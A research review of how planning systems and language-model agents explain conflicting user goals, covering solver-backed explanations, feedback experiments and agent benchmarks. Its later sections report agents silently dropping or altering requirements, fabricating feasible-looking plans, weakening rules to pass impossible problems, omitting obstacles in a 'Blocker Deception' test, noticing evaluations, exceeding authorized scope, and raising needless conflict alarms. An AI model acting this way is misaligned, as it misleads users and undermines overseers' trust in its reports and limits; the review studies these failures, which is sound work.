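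The chat group asked half as many questions as the other group, but one question could trigger many lookups. Their questions led to about 42 lookups per person, nearly twice the number of questions in the other group. The chat group also rated the system higher on every questionnaire item, and the difference was significant for the two items about how much the explanations helped. However, their plans were not clearly better. Half of the conversations consisted of one question and one reply.

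In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to reach higher utility (correlation 0.33, p = 0.007). In the other group, the correlation was not significant (−0.16). Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that explanations in the chat build on one another better than the fixed ones.

As in the 2022 study, the correlation can't show that asking questions raised anyone's score, because people who try harder may both ask more and score higher. A correlation of 0.33 also means that the number of questions accounts for only about 11% of the variation in utility.

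The contrast between the groups is harder to dismiss, since participants were randomly assigned to the chat. But a chat question could cover many goals and a fixed question only one, so the two counts measure different behavior. The contrast also shrinks in an analysis that uses ranks instead of raw numbers to reduce the influence of a few people who ask many questions. The correlations are then 0.32 and almost exactly zero, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the gap (p ≈ 0.06). The earlier version of the 2022 study also used fixed questions, and its correlation was about 0.3, much like the chat's. A cleaner test would limit how many questions randomly chosen participants may ask.

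### Which translations are reliable?

To check the question translator, Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from the chat. The translator got both the question type and the goals right in 91. Most of the errors were in routing. The model sometimes requested unnecessary clarification, which only delays the answer. It also sometimes treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it on without consulting the solver, which is riskier because the reply is then not based on a new computation.

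The 91% may overstate the translator's accuracy. About 62% of the questions in the chat were suggestions that people had clicked on, which the model had phrased around goals available to it. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors were on typed questions, the accuracy on typed questions would be about 76%. However, all the components used GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from April 2025, and current models would probably do better.

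Two of the translations remain untested. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone would solve the same task, which meant participants could not add their own goals. They also did not measure whether the explanation translator summarized the conflicts correctly. With 224 conflicts, the model has to choose which to mention, and a reply that mentions only real conflicts can still omit the one that matters to the user. At least some of this would be easy to test, because whenever a reply claims that certain goals do or do not fit together, a program could look up the claim in the precomputed list.

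OptiChat, a chat system for optimization models in areas such as manufacturing and transport, provides some evidence on this last step. Its first version, presented in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023), explained only models that have no solution. In *OptiChat*, Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) extended it to questions about models that have one. They report that the language model never misstated a result in their tests as long as it had called the right function with the right inputs. But many of these results are short, such as a single number, so they leave less room for error than a selection from hundreds of conflicts.

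### OptiChat and models without a solution

OptiChat starts from an optimization model that an expert has already written. If the model has no solution, the system computes a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the language model describes the conflict in plain terms. The user can then ask about a particular repair, such as how far the production limits would have to rise. OptiChat adds slack variables to those limits alone and finds the smallest total increase that gives the model a solution. In one example, the first facility needs at least 50 more units of capacity. If the user asks to change something like a machine's processing time, the system warns that this may not be possible in practice.

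For why-not questions, OptiChat uses the older method of adding the user's request and solving again. In another example, a user asks why the solution builds neither a steam boiler nor a furnace. The system replies that the cheapest solution with either of them costs $1.329 million instead of $0.673 million. This avoids part of the objection to comparing two plans, because the solver has found the lowest cost of meeting the request. But the reply gives only that cost, so if the user has wishes that the cost doesn't include, it doesn't tell them which of those they would have to give up.

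Chen and colleagues tested the system on 172 questions about 24 models, using several language models. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, it correctly answered 89.7% of the infeasibility questions and 78.4% of the why-not questions. With the older GPT-4o, it correctly answered only 54.1% of the why-not questions. Why-not questions are harder because the language model has to write a new constraint, while for infeasibility questions it only has to choose a ready-made function and fill in the details. Without the ready-made functions, accuracy on infeasibility questions fell to 33.3% with o3 and to zero with GPT-4.1.

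About two thirds of o3's errors were logical. In these cases, the request ran without warning but did not express what the user meant. In the afternoon example, a parent might ask to go shopping before the match and get a correct answer about shopping at any time.

### Turning a conflict into suggestions

Some travel planners also propose what to change. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a language model turns the traveler's request into code for a solver. If no trip meets the request, the solver returns a set of conflicting requirements. The language model then looks up flights, prices or attractions and suggests a change, such as a different destination. The traveler can accept, refuse or explain what they would prefer, and the solver checks the revised request.

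The planner was tested on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips, with six simulated travelers. One traveler accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one particular thing, such as the budget. A test counted as a success if the planner found a possible trip within ten rounds.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% |
| Travelers can only accept or refuse | 70.8% |
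| Model does not see the conflicting requirements | 63.7% |
| No solver | 25.2% |

Naming the conflict improved the model's results by about 15 percentage points on average. It made no real difference for travelers who refused to raise their budget (59.0% with the conflict and 61.5% without). The last row makes the solver look more valuable than it is, because that version made all its suggestions in a single round.

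Success here requires only that a trip exists, even if the traveler could have given up something they cared about less. The model chooses which change to suggest first, and a traveler who accepts it may never learn that other changes would also have worked. A solver has the same influence over the user's decision when it shows only one of several conflicts.

A travel planner from November 2026, described in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), leaves more of the choice to the traveler. When no plan exists, it considers the budget, the number of days, the month and the baggage allowance separately, looking for the smallest change to each that would make a plan possible. It tests every candidate change by running the full planning process, so each option comes with an actual trip. Because it changes one thing at a time, it can miss a combination such as a slightly higher budget and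 one fewer day. In one of the planner's modes, a language model reads the request, but the system must trace every value to the traveler's own words and asks a question if a number, date or destination is unclear.

Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul (2026), in *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery*, use a language model for some of the detection as well. Their assistant helps people order cloud services. The model looks for contradictions in the request, such as a component that must scale automatically but keep one fixed address, while an ordinary program checks whether any provider offers what remains. On 70 test requests, the assistant found 89% of the conflicts, but about 29% of the conflicts it reported were not real. The program made no detection errors, so the errors came from the language model. When the assistant suggested changes, an acceptable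 one was among the first five in 83% of cases. No real users took part, and the system applied the smallest change it had proposed, so it is unknown whether people would understand or like the options.

### Telling the model about the conflict

When a language model writes the solver's input, the solver may find no solution because the user's wishes really conflict or because the model translated them wrongly, for example by giving shopping three hours instead of one. The system should tell the user about a real conflict and correct a translation error itself.

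Many systems treat an error as the model's mistake and have it try again. The tool in *ORPilot* (2026), for example, sends the error back to the model and asks it to revise its work. The paper acknowledges that no revision can help if the user's constraints contradict each other, and proposes that a future version distinguish the model's mistakes from real conflicts and explain the conflicts to the user.

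Without such a step, a model can make the problem solvable by changing what the user asked for without telling them. In one case from the evaluation in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), the repair replaced a required total of 500 with "at least 500". The reviewers marked the result as unfaithful because the lack of a solution did not justify loosening the requirement. In the afternoon example, the equivalent would be a plan that fits in the match, cooking and shopping by assuming that the shopping takes no time.

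*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether naming the conflict prevents this. The experiment used 77 problems, such as seating plans and timetables, 14 of which had no solution. A language model translated each problem into rules for a solver. If the solver found no solution, the model received either a bare error message or a minimal conflict among its own rules, and could revise the rules up to three times.

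DeepSeek-V3.2 presented a false solution to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when given the bare message, but to only one when given the minimal conflict. In one problem, the model had to color four regions that all border each other, using three colors, so that no neighbors matched. After the bare message, it weakened the neighbor rule and returned a coloring in which two neighbors shared a color. When it saw the conflict instead, it kept the rule and reported that the problem had no solution.

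The effect is large, but the conflict may not have caused it. The message with the conflict also told the model to leave its rules unchanged if the problem really had no solution, and the bare message did not. That instruction may have mattered more than the conflict. In the coloring problem, the "minimal conflict" was a single rule that covered every pair of neighbors, so it can hardly have helped the model locate a mistake. A third message, with the instruction but without the conflict, would separate the two effects.

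The bare message also seems to have caused the false solutions, since DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none when Sarkar asked it to solve the impossible problems directly, without a solver. The other model in the study, Gemma 4, gave none with either kind of feedback. It also did better by reasoning step by step without a solver (98.7% correct) than with the solver and the conflicts (89.6%), mainly because it could not translate the scheduling problems properly.

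A better-controlled comparison comes from *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), although its feedback named violated requirements, not minimal conflicts. A language model answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in certain situations, and a solver checked the answers. The instructions were the same each time, and only the feedback on wrong answers differed:

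| Feedback on a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| The same, plus a concrete situation in which the answer fails | 98.5% |

Naming the requirements helped much more than a simple rejection, and a concrete example brought a further gain almost as large. But the example may nearly give away the answer. All 65 questions had an answer, so the experiment tests whether feedback improves repairs, not whether a model will report that something is impossible.

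*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) provides little evidence that minimal conflicts help language models, although the method named after them performed best. Four models worked on 816 problems in which the user adds requirements over four to ten turns. The method, MUS-Repair, beat the best alternative by 1.8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. But it sends a minimal conflict only if the model's own record of the requirements has become contradictory. This happened 212 times with one model and at most four times with each of the others, while answers broke a correctly recorded requirement thousands of times. The model with the largest gain recorded contradictory requirements only twice. Most of the improvement must therefore come from checking the answers and letting the model try again, which the alternatives did not do.

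Nearly all the remaining errors were of this second kind. A model might record that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and then schedule him for Tuesday anyway. Conflict explanations can't prevent this, because the requirements don't conflict. But a program can easily catch the error by comparing each plan with the list of enforced goals before the user sees the plan.

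## Do today's AI agents say when a request cannot be met in full?

Most people who ask an AI system to plan something use a general-purpose chatbot or agent that has no solver to work out which goals conflict. Suppose a parent asks such an agent to fit the match, cooking and shopping into five hours. The agent has to notice that these take six hours, tell the parent, and ideally offer a plan that does fit. It can fail at any of these steps. It may never add up the hours, or it may add them up correctly and then leave the shopping out of the plan without saying so.

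### Contradictions in written instructions

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice and mention contradictions within a single message. They wrote 100 short requests, such as one for an email asking a software developer for a product demo. GPT-4o added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote others that contradicted them, such as asking for exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised any conflict that was open to interpretation, such as a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words. This produced 864 instructions with one contradiction each.

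The researchers first asked each model directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. About half of the instructions in each test did. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × conflicts found / (2 × conflicts found + conflicts missed + false alarms)

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, at 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.3%. GPT-4o scored 84.9%, and random guessing would have scored 49.4%.

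The models did much worse when they received contradictory instructions and nobody asked about conflicts. With one or two contradictions, GPT-4o carried out the request without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user in 45% of cases, more than any other model. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in the other 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so. Some models acknowledged contradictions more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two, and in 64% with five or six. These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often current models fail to mention contradictions.

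He and colleagues conclude that models can recognize conflicts but often fail to convey them. This may be right, but the experiment can't rule out that models often don't check for conflicts. The direct question prompts a model to look for one, and a model that is writing an email may never do so. If so, models need a step that makes them check, rather than a change in how they report their work.

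In the three types of conflict that the researchers examined, models that resolved a contradiction without comment were more likely to follow the requirement that came later in the message. This is often sensible in a conversation, where a later request may be a correction, but the order of a single list of wishes may mean nothing. If agents treat plans in the same way, one might drop the cooking from a parent's plan just because the parent mentioned shopping last.

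The contradictions in this test are also easier to find than many planning conflicts, because each is between two requirements that clearly conflict. In the afternoon example, by contrast, any two of the match, cooking and shopping fit together, and the conflict appears only when someone adds up all three.

### Warnings about conflicts that do not exist

A model without a solver has no proof that goals conflict, so it can miss a real conflict or report one that does not exist. If it misses a conflict, the user may notice that the plan lacks something. A falsely reported conflict may lead the user to give up a goal for no reason, and this mistake is harder to discover because the user never sees the plan that would have met every goal.

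An F1 score does not show which of these mistakes a model makes. But He and colleagues used the same 100 conflict-free instructions in every test, which makes it possible to work out both error rates from the scores they published. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.5% on conflicts about content. This fits 100 conflicts found, none missed and 26 false alarms, since 200/226 is 88.5%. The same calculation for five of the models gives:

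| Model | Real conflicts missed | False alarms on conflict-free instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed almost no conflicts but reported conflicts in about a quarter of the instructions that had none. Some of the models' false alarms may be real conflicts that the annotators overlooked, but such oversights can hardly explain all 72 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

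The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask the user for clarification if they found any. They tested it on four models, using instructions with one contradiction and instructions with none:

| Model | Conflicts ignored without the prompt | Conflicts ignored with the prompt | False alarms with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 4% | 53% |
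| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 16% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the four models raised a false alarm. With it, they mentioned most of the real conflicts but also questioned many requests that had none. GPT-4o raised false alarms three times as often as when it only had to answer yes or no.

The problem would probably be worse in everyday use, where far fewer than half of all requests are likely to contain a contradiction. If one request in ten did, GPT-4o with this prompt would question about 46 of every 100 requests, including 36 that had no conflict. Users who get that many needless questions may well start to ignore them. Meflah and colleagues' cloud-service assistant also raised false alarms.

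### What agents do with everyday requests

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models on longer tasks. Eighteen models each carried out 86 everyday tasks three times, for a total of 4,644 runs. The agents could search the web, run Python code and ask the user questions. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, answering the agents' questions and requesting up to two revisions.

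Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then read each run and classified 23 aspects of the agent's behavior. One of these is how the agent handles requirements that it cannot satisfy together. There are four labels:

| Label | What the agent does | Example for the match, cooking and shopping |
|---|---|---|
| States infeasibility only | Explains the problem but offers no alternative | Points out that the activities take six hours, and stops there |
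| States and offers alternative | Explains the problem and offers something feasible | Also proposes a plan with the match and cooking |
| Silently changes request | Delivers something feasible without mentioning that the original request was not | Returns a plan with the match and cooking, and does not mention shopping |
| Fabricates feasibility | Appears to satisfy the request by breaking or changing a requirement without disclosing it | Returns a plan with all three activities that leaves no time for the shopping |

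The last two labels both describe undisclosed changes, but fabricated feasibility is harder for the user to catch. A parent can see that shopping is missing from a plan, but would have to check the times to notice that a plan with all three activities can't work.

The next table shows how often 14 of the models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, as a share of the runs in which the judge found a conflict:

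| Model | Explained the conflict and offered an alternative |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% |

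The average was 43%. The remaining runs include those in which the agent explained the problem without offering an alternative, so not all of them were undisclosed changes. But Song and colleagues found that Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often violated or changed requirements without making this clear.

Agents' descriptions of how they handle conflicts don't reliably match what they do. When the researchers gave the 14 models a multiple-choice question about their typical behavior ten times each, every model always chose "explains the incompatibility and offers one or more feasible alternatives." In practice, Gemini 3.7 Flash did this less than a quarter as often as Claude Opus 5.

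Running code does not seem to explain the difference between the models either. An agent that can run Python could easily test all 16 combinations of the parent's four goals. Yet the Qwen models often ran code but explained conflicts in well under half of cases, while the GPT-5.6 models often ran none and explained conflicts in about two thirds.

The results depend on the judge, which decides without a solver whether a request is possible. If it wrongly decides that a request is impossible, it could label an agent that met the request as fabricating feasibility. The judge matched the majority view of three human annotators on 84% of labels across all 23 aspects. The annotators agreed with each other only 63% of the time, so many of these judgments are difficult. Each model's share covers only the runs in which the judge found a conflict, so the models did not all face the same conflicts.

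These figures don't count the opposite error, in which an agent tells the user that a feasible request is impossible. None of the four labels applies to such a run, so it is excluded from the calculation. An agent could therefore score well here while raising as many false alarms as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in He and colleagues' test.

Even the best label requires less than a goal-conflict explanation. An agent can get it by proposing the match and cooking, without mentioning that the match and shopping would also fit.

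### Changing the behavior

Song and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change how two Gemma models handle conflicts. They told the models to explain which requirements conflict and why, then stop without suggesting an alternative. The share of runs in which the models did this rose from 1.0% to 7.8% for Gemma 4 31B and from 1.3% to 9.7% for Gemma 4 12B. By comparison, telling the larger model to use emoji and other ornamental symbols throughout raised the share of runs in which it did so from 16.5% to 98.4%.

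The comparison makes conflict handling look harder to change than it may be. The percentages include runs without a conflict, in which the model had nothing to explain, so they could never have come close to 100%. The researchers also deliberately chose each model's rarest behavior as the target, and did not test the more useful instruction to explain the conflict and offer alternatives. The prompt used by He and colleagues had a much larger effect, but they measured it only on instructions that contained a contradiction.

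Training had no clear effect on how one model handled conflicts. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, the model that most often explained conflicts, then measured the distance between the two models' use of the labels on a scale from 0 to 1. For conflict handling, the distance fell from 0.242 to 0.150 when Gemma was trained to imitate the runs, and to 0.190 when it was trained to prefer them to its own. Neither change was statistically significant, and the test covered only 17 tasks. The distance also includes runs without a conflict, so part of the change may come from how often conflicts arose.

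### Obstacles that the agent has already met

An agent can also leave out a problem that it has clearly detected. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, both new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. It also reports that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on a test called Blocker Deception.

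With a missing file, as with a conflict between goals, the user may mistake incomplete work for complete work. These tests also avoid the main ambiguity in He and colleagues' study, because the model has run into the obstacle and the failure is that it doesn't tell the user.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that prompting can make models report problems more often, at least when the obstacle is obvious. But these instructions are built into Codex, so they may not help people who use the same models in other software.

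It is also uncertain how well such tests predict everyday behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than its predecessor did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

Some agents respond to an impossible task by exceeding their permissions. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described a test of whether models stay within their intended scope on difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized targets in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the best models at explaining conflicts in Song and colleagues' everyday tasks, so an agent that is open with users about conflicts in one setting may break rules in another. An agent can also stay within its permissions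 but fail to report that it did not finish.

### Showing users the state of their goals

An agent can also drop a goal when no goals conflict. Song and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent had to carry requirements over from one answer to the next. In an average of 27% of these runs, the agent applied a requirement in some answers but dropped or altered it in others. Users then have to keep track of their own goals, which gets harder as a chat grows longer.

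*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface in which a language model infers the user's goals from each message, merges them with earlier ones, and evaluates whether each response meets them. The interface shows the result next to the message, with an explanation and examples from the text. A side panel shows how well each goal has been met over the conversation, and highlighting helps users compare responses.

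The researchers tested the OnGoal interface with 20 people on a writing task, comparing it with an ordinary chat that did not track goals. People using OnGoal needed less time and effort to achieve their goals. They put less effort into reading the chat and more into reviewing their goals, and they tried new ways of prompting when the model misunderstood them. They also better understood how a model's behavior can derail a conversation. The study was small, but it suggests that people change how they steer a model when they can see which of their goals it has missed.

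However, the interface tracks what has happened to each goal and does not determine which goals can be achieved together. Its evaluations come from a language model and can be wrong, which is one reason Coscia and colleagues recommend letting users correct them. A parent who planned the afternoon with a similar display might notice that every plan with the match and cooking leaves out shopping. The three goals might conflict, but the display would look the same if the agent had kept leaving out shopping by mistake.

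## Do conflict explanations beat a rationale for the chosen plan?

When an agent proposes a plan that includes the match and cooking, it usually gives a rationale, such as that the family needs dinner. A rationale is easy to produce and read, while a goal-conflict explanation needs a solver and may involve dozens of conflicts. The extra effort is worthwhile only if people steer the system better when they see the conflicts.

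No published experiment seems to have directly compared conflict explanations with a rationale for the chosen plan. The planning studies compared people who saw conflicts with people who got no explanation or who saw the same conflicts in another form. The case for either kind of explanation therefore rests on arguments and on studies of related decision aids.

### Three ways to explain one plan

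A causal explanation justifies each step of a plan by what the step makes possible. Eifler's survey mentions a system that used such explanations to help people set up a home entertainment system when something unexpected forced a change of plan.

A causal explanation can be correct without showing that the step is a good choice. Driving gets the children to the match, but cycling might too. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, make this objection to a related method for learned agents. The method shows that an action contributes to the goal, but not why the agent preferred that action to another.

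Model reconciliation is based on the idea that a plan puzzles people because they understand the task differently from the system. Suppose the parent thinks the shop closes at eight, but it closes at six, before the match ends. A plan that puts the shopping first then looks needlessly awkward. The system looks for a small set of corrections to the parent's beliefs that would make its plan look best to them. Here it would mention the closing time and leave out facts that make no difference.

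The original method assumes that the system knows what the user believes, although later versions can handle a range of possible beliefs. Krarup and colleagues point out that users and planners may also disagree about what makes a plan good, and that researchers working on this method have paid little attention to such differences. Learning when the shop closes will not help if the parent dislikes the plan because seeing grandmother matters more than a cooked dinner.

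Krarup and colleagues answer questions with an alternative plan. When the user asks why the plan does A rather than B, the system adds B to the planning problem as a constraint and solves the problem again. It then shows the new plan next to the original, highlighting the differences and costs. The user can keep adding constraints until satisfied with a plan or an explanation.

To find out what people ask about plans, the researchers showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 fit one of seven contrastive types. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action, while only 17 questions asked why an action was missing. None of the types is about a missing goal. Participants probably had no dropped goals to ask about, because the method assumes that the user and the planner have the same goals, so the absence of such a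 type is weak evidence that people have little use for goal-conflict explanations.

### One alternative or all of them

Eifler and colleagues objected that a single alternative can mislead. For example, the parent asked about shopping and got a plan that dropped the match and added a visit to grandmother.

A better choice of alternative can address only one of the two complaints in this objection. A solver that kept as many of the current goals as possible would return a plan with shopping and either the match or cooking, so the plan would not include the irrelevant visit. But if the parent saw only the plan with shopping and the match, they would still not know that they could have chosen cooking instead of the match.

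With Krarup and colleagues' method, the parent can reply by asking for a plan with shopping and cooking, but has to think of that question. Successful examples, however many, also don't show that the match, cooking and shopping cannot all fit. To learn this, the parent would have to request all three and be told that there is no plan, and Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such cases to future work.

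Sometimes the planner cannot determine whether a request is impossible. In one computational test, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions at random and replaced any that the planner could prove unsolvable. It still failed to answer 86 of them within the time limit. A user whose question times out doesn't know whether to give up a goal or wait longer.

When the planner succeeds, finding an alternative plan takes only one more run, which in the tests was typically no more than four seconds slower than the original run. The alternative can also show that the first plan was poor. On harder problems, many of the random constraints led to a better plan than the planner's first one. A list of goal conflicts would not show this, because it covers only which goals can be achieved together, not how efficiently the plan achieves them.

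A concrete plan also shows the user what would happen. A parent who learns that going shopping means they can't do both the match and cooking still doesn't know how late everyone would get home. This matters if Smith was right that people discover their preferences by reacting to plans.

In the 2022 planning study, 14% of the suggestions from people who got no explanations were about how the task worked. Eifler gives the example of whether a truck can "go back the same way it came". A plan in which a truck turns around would answer that, but a list of conflicts cannot. Some of the people who did get explanations asked for animated plans or a timeline of how their choices filled the available time.

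A system could easily offer both kinds of answer, because proving that a conflict is minimal already requires a plan for each way of dropping one goal. If the parent asks about shopping, the system could show that the match, cooking and shopping do not all fit together, along with one plan for shopping and the match and another for shopping and cooking. The parent would then see how each option would work in practice.

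### The closest experiments

Krarup and colleagues tested their system on 20 volunteers, who imagined working in a warehouse and asked questions about a plan for it. Ten saw the comparison with highlighted differences and costs. The other ten saw the same kind of alternative plan next to the original, but had to find the differences themselves. The first group asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the second, and rated the explanations more satisfying (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3).

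The study shows that people like having the differences pointed out. It doesn't show whether an alternative plan helps, because both groups had one. It also measured satisfaction, not the quality of people's decisions. The difference in satisfaction is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of about one in ten million is consistent with treating around 160 ratings as independent, but they came from only 20 people, and one person's ratings tend to be similar.

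Participants' comments suggest an alternative plan was not always enough. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", which a comparison with a single alternative cannot provide. Others wanted the rules behind the plan or a picture of what the robots were doing.

A study by Sreedharan and colleagues comes closer to comparing a general reason with a single example. Participants read a conversation in which Alice asks for a different delivery plan and Bob must explain why it is impossible, then chose the explanation they preferred. One option named a necessary subgoal that no plan could reach. Like a goal conflict, this is a fact about every plan. Another option showed how one example plan would fail, and a third combined the two.

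About 75% of the 60 valid answers favored an explanation that included the subgoal. However, two of the three options included it, so random choices would have produced 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. About 69% favored an explanation that included the failed plan. The most popular option, with 44%, included both. In a separate comparison with 39 valid answers, only about 5% preferred a list of three failed plans to an explanation with the subgoal.

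People therefore seem to want a general reason and perhaps one example, but not a full list of failures. The study does not show which explanation would have helped them make a better choice. It also did not include a rationale for a successful plan, which an agent would normally offer.

A direct test would give three groups the same planner and the same conflicting goals. One group would get reasons for the proposed plan, another would get an alternative plan, and the third would be told which goals conflict. The answers would need to be similar in length and arrive about equally fast, since differences in waiting time could affect the results. Ideally, participants would also plan something of their own.

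### Do explanations protect people from bad advice?

A rationale usually supports a recommendation, so it may persuade people even when the recommendation is wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, where 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious characters. The AI's recommendation was right in about 71% of cases.

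Some participants got a one-sided explanation, which gave only the reasons for the recommended exercise. Others got a contrastive explanation, which compared the recommended exercise with the one laypeople would probably have chosen. For someone who wants to lose weight, for example, the contrastive explanation might be that running is better cardio exercise than Pilates. Everyone also completed five tasks without AI before and after this part of the study.

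| | No AI | One-sided explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the main part | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | – | 58% | 58% |
| Correct choices afterwards, without AI | 32% | 39% | 47% |

People learned more from the contrastive explanations than from one-sided ones, and the difference was statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that a comparison can teach people more than a rationale, although the researchers tested learning only immediately afterwards. But the comparison did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI support chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same questions.

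The design may be partly responsible. Whenever the recommended exercise was wrong, the system compared it with one that was even worse, so the bad advice looked good. Even a true comparison can mislead users in this way if it includes only one alternative. Showing all the alternatives would avoid this, but only when there are few of them.

In another version, people chose an exercise first, and the system then explained why the AI's choice was better than theirs. This resembles the answer to a why-not question, in which users name the alternative. Participants followed the wrong recommendations just as often (59%) and felt less competent and less free to choose.

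Tim Miller, a researcher in explainable AI, has proposed that systems make no recommendation and instead show users the evidence for and against each option, leaving the decision to them. Goal-conflict explanations also leave the decision to the user, so tests of his proposal are relevant here, but their results conflict.

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. They used the evidence more often when they saw it for every option than when they saw a recommendation or only an explanation. Kornowicz (2024) reports in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that showing evidence for every option led to better decisions and took no more time.

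Kornowicz's own experiment, in which 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, found no such benefit. Participants were scored on the average squared difference between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores were better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
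| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 |

The group that had to request the evidence, as Miller proposes, had the worst average, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Each person made only four estimates, so luck strongly affected the scores. Only 63% of the people who had to request evidence opened all of it in every round. In the planning studies, some people likewise never asked a question, so a system that waits for questions will not help everyone.

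In both experiments, the evidence came from a model that predicts an uncertain fact, and such evidence can support a wrong conclusion. In contrast, the task description determines whether goals conflict, and a certificate can prove that they do. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers from a language model when the answers listed sources. This suggests that support people can check may be safer than support they have to take on trust.

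Even when accuracy stays the same, a recommendation can change how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. To measure how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme, Benk and Miller used a formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

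H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes that they accept. Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means no leaning toward accepting or rejecting themes, and a higher score means more reluctance to accept them. Someone who accepts half of the real themes and 1% of the false ones scores 1.16, which was also the study's baseline.

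A recommendation lowered the score by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it was not necessarily harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations moved users closer to neutral. The same shift would be worrying in a forensic investigation, where accepting a false match could mean accusing an innocent person. The most relevant finding for planning is that the largest shift came from a recommendation with an explanation, the form a typical rationale takes.

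### Are the stated reasons true?

A language model can also give a false reason. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, describe a system that plans which courses a student takes each semester. They asked GPT-4o why a programming course was not in the third semester. Moving it there would have broken no rule, and the new plan would have been just as good. But GPT-4o, which had the plan and the data, replied that the move would violate the prerequisite timing of other courses earlier in the plan.

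Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest that the model answered as if there must be an obstacle because the question assumed one. A solver would have found no conflict, so the correct answer was that the student could take the course in either semester. This single example from an older model does not show how often such errors occur, but it does show how a false rationale can make someone give up an option for no reason.

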